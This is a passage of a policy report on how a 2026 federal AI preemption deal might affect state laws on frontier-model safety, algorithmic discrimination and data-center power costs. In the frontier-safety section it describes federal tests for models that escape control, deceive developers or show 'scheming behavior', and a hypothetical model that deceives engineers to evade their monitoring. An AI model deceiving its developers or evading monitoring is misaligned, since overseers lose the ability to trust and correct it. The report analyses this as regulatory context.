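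Blackburn's idea of protecting creators may have extended beyond digital replicas. In March, her office listed copyright, training-data subpoenas and the labeling of AI-generated content alongside digital replicas under "Protecting Creators." A bar on all state laws in this area could therefore also have threatened California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI providers to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate. It would have affected state law less on copyright, because federal law already prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright.

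The copyright provisions were also among the hardest for the two sides to agree on. Blackburn's draft would have declared that unauthorized training on copyrighted works is not fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. In its framework, the White House took the position that such training does not violate copyright law but left the question to the courts, as Manatt noted. MLex reported that the package would include the NO FAKES Act but mentioned no other bill on creators' rights. California's training-data law would most likely have survived, although it would have been at risk if the negotiators had added the subpoena provision and barred states from regulating the same subject.

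## State laws on frontier-model safety

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier-model developers to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The deal, as Blackburn and her office described it, would have left all three laws in place, because neither account listed catastrophic risk among the subjects states could no longer regulate. That could have changed if the final package had included the federal testing program for advanced AI from Blackburn's March draft. Her office said that states could not legislate on the package's subject matter, and the testing program would arguably have made frontier safety part of that subject matter.

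### What the three laws require

The laws mainly require disclosure. A developer must write and publish its own plan for preventing a catastrophe and report serious incidents to the state. California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill that followed, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch."

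All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any company that trains one has some duties, such as publishing a report when it releases the model. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers," which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework explaining what level of risk they consider catastrophic, how they would reduce that risk, how they protect the model from theft, and who in the company oversees these decisions. The states count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or property damage would arise from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the state laws with the House draft.

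| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one | Same | Same, with a yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
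| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law also protects employees who report safety violations and sets up a group to plan a public computing service for researchers.

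New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The new maximum for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the heaviest duties.

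The final version of New York's RAISE Act kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. New York could use those rules to move away from California's approach without passing another statute.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature during the June talks, and he signed it on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that the act made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

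The auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by doing the little it had promised. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

### Catastrophic risk under Blackburn's descriptions

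None of the three bills that Blackburn's office named regulates how a developer prepares for a model that could escape its control or help someone build a weapon. Even a court that defined each bill's subject broadly would struggle to fit SB 53 within any of those subjects.

One of the four areas in Blackburn's June 17 speech, censorship and bias in how companies train AI, overlaps slightly with frontier safety, because frontier frameworks can also describe training. But a framework that describes how a company trains its model to refuse help with a biological weapon is not a rule about political bias. MLex reported that her proposal would let states continue to regulate AI "in many areas," and frontier safety was probably one of them.

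Blackburn's label for another area, "protecting communities," leaves a small doubt about frontier safety. In March, her office used that label for electric rates, job loss and the Energy Department's program for testing advanced AI. A clause that barred states from acting on all of these could have reached frontier safety. Nothing in MLex's account suggests that she meant this, and her speech is better evidence of the June deal than a heading in an older press release.

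Under the narrow deal, a company would also have had only a weak argument that the state laws obstructed the federal act's purposes. An act about children and digital replicas has no evident purpose concerning catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would obstruct little. Congress could have strengthened the argument by declaring that the act's purpose was to set a national policy for all AI that was "minimally burdensome", as Trump's December order put it.

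### The federal testing program in the March draft

Title VI of the March draft, which Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published as the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, would have created the Energy Department program. Title VI has no clause on state law, so by itself it would have left the three state laws in force, except perhaps where a state required a developer to disclose classified results.

Developers could not release a model without taking part in the program, whereas the state laws mostly require them to publish and report information. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves). Testers would try to estimate how likely the model was to escape human control, help a foreign adversary build weapons, threaten critical infrastructure or deceive its developers. The title has no revenue threshold,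 so it would cover a start-up with no sales that had trained a large enough model.

The draft's two sections headed "Preemption" would not have overridden the state laws either. Section 734 overrides state law "only where State law conflicts with" the title it belongs to, which lets people sue over defective AI products. Section 1701 protects generally applicable laws. SB 53 probably isn't one, since it applies only to frontier developers, but it would need that protection only if another part of the act would otherwise override it.

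The title on defective products might even have made the state laws more powerful. It treats a product that violates an applicable safety statute as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. If a developer ignored the safety framework it published under SB 53, and its model then helped someone cause a disaster, the victims could argue that the violation made the model defective under federal law. The developer would reply that the federal rule covers only products that themselves violate a statute, whereas SB 53 regulates what companies do and publish. A court might accept that reply, but the victims' argument shows how far the March text was from overriding state safety laws.

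Blackburn said the preemption would cover only what was in the bill, so state frontier-safety laws would stand if the package left out Title VI. Including Title VI would make frontier safety one of the bill's subjects. The broader rule that Blackburn and her office described, a bar on state laws about those subjects, might then override state laws that Title VI itself left alone.

The number of those laws the deal would override depends on how a court defined the subject. If the subject was government testing of advanced models, most of the state requirements would probably remain in force, because publishing a framework and reporting an incident are not tests. Illinois's audits would be harder to defend because Title VI also provides for independent assessments, though the Illinois auditors check a company's compliance rather than a model's abilities. If the subject was the risks of advanced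 AI, the deal could override all three laws.

Title VI's testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If it lapsed, a package-wide bar with no end date would still have prevented states from regulating the subject, which could also have left a gap in protection.

It is unclear whether the negotiators wanted Title VI. The reports on the June talks do not mention it, and the White House had chosen a different approach in a June executive order, which set up a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government before release. But MLex used the March draft's name, the "Trump America AI Act," for the bill that Blackburn expected to reveal soon, which is another sign that she was revising the long draft.

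### The clause in the December outline

An older version of Blackburn's plan threatened these laws more directly. Section 4 of her office's December outline, which she later dropped, covered state rules on frontier developers "related to the management of catastrophic risk." Managing that risk is the main purpose of all three state laws.

If the negotiators had restored that clause, it would almost certainly have overridden the requirements for frameworks, incident reports and audits. It would probably also have overridden the protections for employees who report dangers, at least where the danger was catastrophic. California could still have planned its public computing service, because offering computing power to researchers does not regulate frontier developers.

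In exchange, Section 4 would have imposed federal duties much like the state ones, whereas the 2025 moratorium included no such duties. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy would have reviewed the Section 4 duties each year and recommended updates.

The possible results for the three state laws were:

| Form of the deal | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Federal rules on frontier safety |
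|---|---|---|
| Three bills, as Blackburn's office described them | Stand | None |
| Four areas, as Blackburn described them | Almost certainly stand | None named |
| Title VI added, with no package-wide bar on its subject | Stand, except perhaps for disclosure of classified results | Mandatory Energy Department testing |
| Title VI added, with a package-wide bar on its subject | May fall, depending on how courts define the subject | Mandatory Energy Department testing |
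| December clause restored | Main requirements fall | Plans, transparency reports and reports to the Department of Homeland Security |

The last three rows are inferences about what the negotiators could have added. The White House framework's bar on state regulation of AI development would have been another way to override the laws. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) described the March draft as more limited than that framework. The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would probably have suspended all three laws for three years.

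### One incident under different versions of the deal

Suppose that in March 2028, when all the state requirements are in effect, a developer with $2 billion in revenue discovers that its newest model has been deceiving the company's engineers to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. State laws treat this kind of deception as a serious incident even if nobody has been hurt, although most of their other categories require actual harm.

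Without a federal deal, a company that makes the discovery on March 1 must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by March 16, and in New York and Illinois by March 4. If the model posed an imminent danger to someone's life, California's deadline would be 24 hours. A company that missed California's ordinary deadline could owe up to $1 million.

New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, so the state might accept a federal report in place of a state one. That option would be useful only if a federal agency had such a standard.

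The narrow deal would change none of these deadlines. KOSA might give the company new duties toward a 15-year-old user, and the NO FAKES Act might let a singer sue over a fake recording. But neither act deals with a developer losing control of its model, so the company would still send its three reports.

If the package added Title VI without a broader bar, the company would still have to report to the states. The Energy Department might already know that the model was prone to deception, because its tests would look for "scheming behavior," and it could ask the company for more information. But Title VI does not require developers to report incidents they discover themselves. If a package-wide bar overrode the state reporting rules, the company would not have to disclose the incident unless the department asked about it.

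Under the December clause, the company would report to the Department of Homeland Security instead of the states. The outline calls for regular reports to the department and a way for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously. It does not set a deadline for incident reports or specify whether they would be mandatory. A bill could have supplied those details. Unless it also required the department to share reports, California's emergency officials might not learn that a company in their state no longer knew what its model was doing.

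### Should there be one federal safety standard?

The case for replacing the state laws is easier to make for frontier models than for most other AI products. A company usually trains one model and sells access to it everywhere, so it can't readily build a separate version for Illinois. The White House framework relied on that point and on national security. An engineered virus used in an attack would spread across state borders, and federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that a state emergency office lacks.

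Separate state laws also create extra work for large developers, which have to meet different deadlines for reporting incidents, pay for an audit in Illinois, and keep their ownership and business details on file with agencies in New York and Illinois. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. More differences may follow, as Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license independent organizations to check AI systems.

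The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes fierce lobbying by technology companies against Illinois's bill, but lists Anthropic and OpenAI as exceptions. Both would be among the companies most affected by the bill, which weakens the claim that developers cannot tolerate state rules. They may still prefer one federal law to three state laws.

Supporters of a single standard also disagreed about what it should require. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objected to Title VI's mandatory testing, partly because collecting companies' model weights would give hackers another target. It noted that the Energy Department had suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014. The think tank preferred voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already works with frontier developers.

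Voluntary testing would protect trade secrets better, and a company might be more open with testers who could not block a release. But if Congress had overridden the state laws and relied on voluntary testing alone, the uniform federal standard would have been too weak to replace them, because a developer could have refused testing without penalty and its incident reports would have become voluntary too.

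State officials replied that they were acting because Congress had not. When he signed SB 53, Newsom said California could shape AI policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework," according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. His argument would be much weaker if Congress passed such a framework. The June deal, as Blackburn described it, would not have created one for catastrophic risk.

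The states can also reply that their laws already come close to a single standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states' laws had created "essentially a national framework." New York rewrote its act to match California's more closely. Illinois responded to the companies' concern about conflicting rules by barring its cities and counties from regulating AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

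On the current texts, the states have the stronger argument. A developer that reported every serious incident within 72 hours, and the most urgent ones within 24, would meet all three states' deadlines. It could also write one framework for all three and have an auditor check it for Illinois. The states conflict much more over chatbots, where New York's legislature voted to ban for minors a product that California allows them to use.

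The similarity may not last, because New York's office can write new rules and any of the legislatures can amend its law. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) predicted that states would keep legislating until Congress stopped them. The narrow deal would have let them keep doing so on frontier safety. Because it would not have created a national safety standard, developers that wanted one had a reason to press for the December clause.

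## State laws on algorithmic discrimination

The deal would probably have left state laws on algorithmic discrimination in force. These laws regulate the software that employers, lenders and others use to choose among people, and none of the three bills that Blackburn's office named covers such choices. However, in a June 17 speech, she said states could not regulate "censorship and bias in the training of AI systems," according to MLex. She most likely meant bias against political views. If she meant every kind of bias, the deal could have overridden rules in Illinois, Texas and New York City.

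### Disparate impact and intent

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system's results disadvantage people because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, which requires no intent. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule excludes far more people from one group than from another and the employer can't show that the job requires it. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where the company's diploma and test requirements had kept Black workers out of better jobs without measuring whether they could do them.

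Suppose screening software advances 80 of 200 men (40%) and 36 of 150 women (24%) to an interview. The women's "impact ratio" is 24 divided by 40, or 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact. The employer can defend the software by showing that it measures something needed for the job.

Such a gap can arise unintentionally. If engineers train a model on the past hires of a company that mostly hired men, the model may give higher scores to résumés with details that are common on men's résumés. A ban on intentional discrimination would not cover that employer's use of the model, but a ban on disparate impact might.

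### What Colorado repealed and what it kept

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered both forms. It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A developer that learned its system had probably caused such discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Each violation could cost $20,000.

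The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis warned when he signed it that it created a "complex compliance regime," and the legislature later postponed it to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, notes that the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

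Most of what remains concerns explanations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes how the new act works when software "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, loan, insurance, schooling or health care:

1. The company must disclose beforehand that it uses the software.
2. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's role in it.
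3. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask a human to reconsider. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the software. The company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable."

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

The new act still deals with one aspect of discrimination, which is liability. If someone sues under Colorado's existing antidiscrimination law over a decision that software influenced, the court divides liability between the software's developer and its user according to fault. The act also voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so an employer could not require its software supplier to pay for the employer's own discrimination.

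By the time Blackburn spoke, Colorado had repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, so the deal could have overridden only the milder replacement. The administration kept citing the old law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal specifically mentioned the repealed ban.

SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In draft rules of October 6, the attorney general kept that date and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the promise would not bind future enforcement. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules appeared.

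### Illinois, Texas and New York City

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, amended the state's main civil-rights statute, the Illinois Human Rights Act. It forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline or firing, so a worker doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and must give notice when they use AI for these decisions. Workers can file a complaint with the state's Department of Human Rights and can eventually sue.

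Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect the same day, instead prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The state attorney general enforces the act, with penalties of up to $200,000 for each violation a company cannot cure.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish the tool's impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the software in the example above, with its ratio of 0.6, would comply as long as the employer published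 the number. A rejected woman could then use that number as evidence in a discrimination suit.

### The lawsuit over "false results"

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also challenged Colorado's SB 24-205 in court, suing the state's attorney general on April 9, 2026. In its complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI called the law an attempt "to embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems. The company argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and regulated business outside Colorado.

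The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. It had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the department's two-part equal-protection argument. The department argued that Colorado compelled developers to discriminate, because companies could prevent unintended racial or sexual disparities only by taking race and sex into account. It also argued that Colorado allowed developers to discriminate for the sake of diversity, citing an exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination."

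In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate added that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results." Trump's December executive order had included the same complaint.

That complaint is most plausible when a prediction is accurate. Suppose software predicts how long applicants will stay in a job, and correctly finds that people with long commutes leave sooner. If those people are disproportionately Black, an employer worried about disparate impact might give commuting less weight, which would make the predictions less accurate. But SB 24-205 covered only unlawful disparities, and disparate-impact law generally lets an employer keep a criterion that the job requires, unless a less discriminatory one would serve as well. The law also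 regulated what a company did about a risk of discrimination, and did not require software to misstate facts such as the length of a commute.

In other cases, removing a disparity makes the results more accurate. If managers underrated women for years and engineers trained a model on those ratings, the model will score women too low. The administration's complaint therefore applies to, at most, some uses of a law like Colorado's.

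The court had not ruled on any of these arguments when Colorado replaced the law. On April 27, the court granted a joint request from xAI and the attorney general to suspend enforcement. The order also bars the attorney general from opening investigations into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's next request for an injunction. It covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same legislative session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

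Sources differ on xAI's deadline for that request. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated that it was June 11, 28 days after Polis signed the new law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the 28 days could run from either replacement legislation or the attorney general's final regulations, which were still in draft in October. Enforcement remained suspended and the suit was still pending on October 8, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

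The Justice Department has much less to attack in SB 26-189, because a company can tell an applicant why its software rejected her without changing the software's results. xAI could still argue that the state has no right to force it to publish explanations. The equal-protection argument would threaten Illinois's law, which covers discriminatory effects, more than Texas's, which covers only intentional discrimination. The argument could also endanger federal disparate-impact law. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether such rules were consistent with equal protection.

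### What "bias" meant in Blackburn's speech

The phrase about bias in training is MLex's paraphrase, so Blackburn's earlier documents are the best evidence of what she meant. The most detailed of them suggest she meant political bias.

Title VIII of the March draft would require every provider of a high-risk AI system to hire an independent auditor each year to look for "viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation," according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). Companies would send the audit reports to the FTC, Barnes & Thornburg noted. Senator Blackburn's office said in its March summary that the purpose was to combat a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures." The last item in her list of four Cs, which was "conservatives" in the spring and "censorship" in June, also supports this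 reading.

The White House framework had treated censorship in the same way. According to Latham & Watkins, it asked Congress to stop federal agencies from pressuring technology companies to change content for partisan reasons. That section did not mention hiring or lending. The preemption section did not directly propose limits on state rules for automated decisions, according to Duball's *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*. Some of the framework's general demands could still have affected such rules, especially its objection to burdening people who use AI lawfully.

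If "bias" meant political bias, the deal would have overridden few or no existing laws on algorithmic discrimination, but it would have stopped states from passing rules on politically slanted AI, including rules that a Republican legislature might have wanted to pass to protect conservatives.

Other evidence suggests that Blackburn had race, sex and age in mind. The December outline from Blackburn's office called for audits to prevent discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation," and counted systems used in employment as high-risk. Blackburn (2026) used nearly the same words on April 27 in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*. Title VIII of Blackburn's March draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, is headed "Bias Mitigation and Equity."

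The April article is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because its description of the bill seems to come partly from the December outline. For example, the article describes a federal right to sue companies that train AI on people's data without explicit consent, a right that appears in the December outline but not in the March summary. The heading of Title VIII may also come from the December outline.

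A stronger argument for the broad reading is that the administration and its allies regarded laws like Colorado's as a *cause* of political bias. When it joined xAI's suit, the Justice Department accused states of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology." Title XVI of the March draft would let federal agencies buy only "unbiased" language models, and it defines that term to exclude models manipulated in favor of "an ideological dogma, such as diversity, equity, and inclusion." On that view, a state that makes an employer correct a racial disparity is imposing political bias, so a bar on state rules about political bias might also cover that state's law.

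In a statement that Senator Blackburn's office published in April, Mike Davis, the conservative operative behind the "four Cs" phrase, praised the bill for resisting "bias mandates" from Democratic-led states. He also said it carried out the president's policy of ending "algorithmic discrimination" mandates "that force false outputs." But the March draft contained no clause that would have ended those mandates.

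Even the broad reading might not cover the Illinois and New York City laws, because Blackburn reportedly spoke of bias in *training*, and those laws regulate what employers do with finished software. A company could respond that retraining the model was the only practical way to remove a disparity, much as Bullock expects companies to argue under the House draft. That argument would be stronger against Illinois's law, which forbids a discriminatory effect, than against New York City's, which only requires employers to measure one.

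| Law | Three bills | Four areas, if "bias" is political | Four areas, if "bias" includes race, sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Stands | Stands | Mostly stands, since it requires explanations and reviews |
| Illinois: HB 3773 | Stands | Probably stands | May fall, unless a carve-out for general laws saves it |
| Texas: ban on intentional discrimination by AI | Stands | Stands | May fall |
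| New York City: Local Law 144 | Stands | Probably stands | May fall, especially if the federal act has its own bias audits |
| A new state law requiring audits for political slant | Stands | Falls | Falls |

The political reading is more likely, because Blackburn was probably describing a revision of the March draft. But the White House had said it wanted to end laws like Colorado's, and it could have asked for broader wording.

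If Congress had kept the March audits and barred states and cities from regulating any bias in AI, an employer in New York City would no longer have had to publish how its software treated women or Black applicants. The software's provider, however, would have had to pay an auditor to check how it treated Republicans. The December outline would have left a smaller gap in protection, because its federal audits covered all protected characteristics.

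### A rejected applicant and the carve-outs

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper in Chicago and 400 other people apply for a job. The employer's software gives her a low score, and nobody reads her résumé. Nobody meant to exclude older people, but the software's maker had trained it on employees the employer had promoted, most of whom were under 40.

Under Illinois's HB 3773, an older job applicant screened by AI software could bring a claim based on the software's effect on older applicants. She might also complain that the employer never told her it was using AI. Federal law would help her less, because in 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois ruled that outside job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination statute.

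If the deal bars states from regulating any bias in AI but, as Blackburn said it would, spares consumer protection, the bookkeeper would struggle to use that exception because she was looking for work and had bought nothing. Illinois also treats her claim as a civil rights matter.

A carve-out for generally applicable law, such as Section 1701 of the March draft, would help her more. HB 3773 is part of the Illinois Human Rights Act, which is generally applicable because it covers employment decisions whether or not a computer makes them. The employer would reply that the court should consider the AI amendment by itself, and that it applies only to AI.

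Law firms disagree about which state laws Section 1701 spares. Fox Rothschild's summary describes it as sparing "laws addressing artificial intelligence," which would protect all four laws in the table. The text seems narrower, requiring a law to be generally applicable to qualify. Barnes & Thornburg was more cautious, concluding that many state bias-audit and algorithmic-accountability laws "may survive" and that companies should not assume they could retire their compliance programs. If only generally applicable laws qualify, Illinois has a good argument that its law survives, while Texas and New York City have a harder one because their rules are standalone and apply only to AI or automated tools.

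If the court accepted the employer's argument, the bookkeeper could no longer rely on the Human Rights Act's AI amendment, which was written for situations like hers. The rest of the act would still apply, so she could sue under its older ban on age discrimination, but the employer could dispute whether that ban covers unintended effects.

In Denver, by contrast, an employer would have to explain the bookkeeper's rejection within 30 days once Colorado's SB 26-189 is in force and the attorney general can enforce it. If the software had misread the dates on her résumé, she could correct them and ask for a human review. The act defines "consumer" to include job applicants and treats violations as unfair or deceptive trade practices. Only the attorney general can pursue violations, so the bookkeeper could not sue the employer for breaking those rules. The act therefore almost exactly fits Blackburn's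 description of what states would keep.

In Houston, the applicant would have no case under the Texas AI act, with or without the deal, because nobody intended to discriminate. In New York City, she would learn in advance that software would screen her, but the published audit would not cover age.

She would keep her federal rights under any version of the deal. At the conference where Blackburn spoke, New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez cited lawsuits over "mass algorithmic bias in hiring processes" involving Workday, a maker of hiring software. The best known of these lawsuits relies on federal statutes. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed it to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, but courts in Chicago do not have to follow that judge's interpretation of the age-discrimination law.

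The safest solution for the bookkeeper would be a carve-out that named state civil-rights laws and expressly included their AI provisions. Blackburn had named only consumer protection, and the White House framework's examples of general laws to spare from preemption also left out civil rights.

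## State laws on data centers, electricity costs and AI job losses

Blackburn's June 17 speech is the only account of the talks in which the deal would override state laws on electricity costs or job losses. Most coverage that month, including Mitchell's article of the same day, described the package by its named bills and didn't mention this. If Blackburn meant what MLex reported, state rules on reporting AI layoffs were the most likely to be overridden, followed by laws that make data centers pay for their own power. But this ranking is based on a reporter's paraphrase of one speech, so it is much less certain than the findings on children's safety.

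### Who pays for a data center's power

States regulate what households and businesses pay for electricity, usually through a commission that approves prices for each class of customer. The federal government regulates wholesale power sales and transmission between states. Large data centers strain this system because serving one can require new power lines, substations and generating plants. If a utility with 100,000 customers spends $40 million on a substation for one data center and spreads the cost evenly, each customer pays $400.

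Many states have passed laws since 2025 to keep data centers from passing electricity costs on to other customers. About a third of the data-center energy laws enacted in the current two-year period make the data centers cover those costs, according to MultiState.

Tennessee, Blackburn's own state, has one of the plainest laws on data center electricity costs. Governor Bill Lee signed the Data Center Cost Responsibility Act in May 2026 (Ramanan and Donalds, 2026, *States are stepping up to protect households from rising energy bills*). It applies to data centers expected to need 50 megawatts within three years, and bars cities and utilities from paying for or absorbing the cost of electrical infrastructure that serves these sites. Other customers can file complaints. An average data center uses 5 to 10 megawatts, so the law affects only very large ones.

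Florida's SB 484 has the same threshold but lists the costs a data center must cover, including its connection, new transmission and new generation. It also prohibits passing the risk of a data center's nonpayment on to other customers. The law took effect on July 1. Local governments keep their authority over planning and land development, according to the summary in the Florida Senate's *Data Centers* (2026).

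Oregon's POWER Act, passed in 2025, created a separate price class for data centers. Before the law, data centers served by Portland General Electric paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid close to 20, according to a watchdog group cited in *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026). Part of that gap reflects the lower cost of delivering power in bulk, so it doesn't show how much households were subsidizing data centers, if at all. On July 7, state regulators approved higher prices for some data centers and lower ones for other customers (Plautz, 2026, *Oregon regulators hike power rates for data centers*).

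Texas's 2025 law, SB 6, applies to any customer on the state's main grid that needs 75 megawatts or more. These customers must pay for connection studies and upgrades, and utilities can disconnect them when the grid is under stress, according to ArentFox Schiff's *State Regulation of Data Centers in 2026* (2026).

A federal ban on state laws about "electric rates" would realistically have threatened laws on how data centers affect other customers' bills. If courts had read the words literally, states could no longer have passed laws about anyone's power prices. Blackburn is very unlikely to have meant that, because Congress would have needed a new federal regulator for every household's bill.

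### Pauses on construction, and Sachs's reply

Maine nearly became the first state to pause data-center construction. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have banned data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027 (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026. Five days later, the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the required two-thirds.

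Governor Janet Mills would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. She did sign a separate bill that excludes data-center projects from some state business incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

Representative Melanie Sachs, who sponsored LD 307 and chairs the legislature's energy committee, heard Blackburn speak on June 17. Sachs rejected the idea that preemption could have a "light touch," then told the conference that opinion in Maine had changed within a year. She said people had been ready to accept that "AI is coming, so there's really nothing you can do about it," but now thought they could act, and that members of town select boards were being asked new questions about data centers.

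The deal would not have overridden Maine's pause, since the pause never became law, but it could have stopped Sachs from trying again. A second bill with an exemption for Jay might well have won the governor's signature. In her reply, she objected to preemption in general but did not address how Blackburn's clause would treat construction. Blackburn had mentioned electric rates but not pauses.

New York's legislature had just passed its own one-year halt to permits for new data centers above 20 megawatts, along with new rate classes for electricity and water, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Gonzalez, who was also at the conference, said states should remain "idea beds for a good national standard."

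On July 14, four weeks after the speech, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a narrower pause by executive order. It suspends state environmental permits for new data centers of 50 megawatts or more for one year, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). New York had few data centers at the time (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to...*, 2026), but developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of them to its grid.

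New York's pause would probably not have escaped preemption just because it was a governor's order and not a statute. Blackburn said that states could not "legislate," but preemption clauses often cover regulations and enforcement as well as statutes.

### Layoff notices

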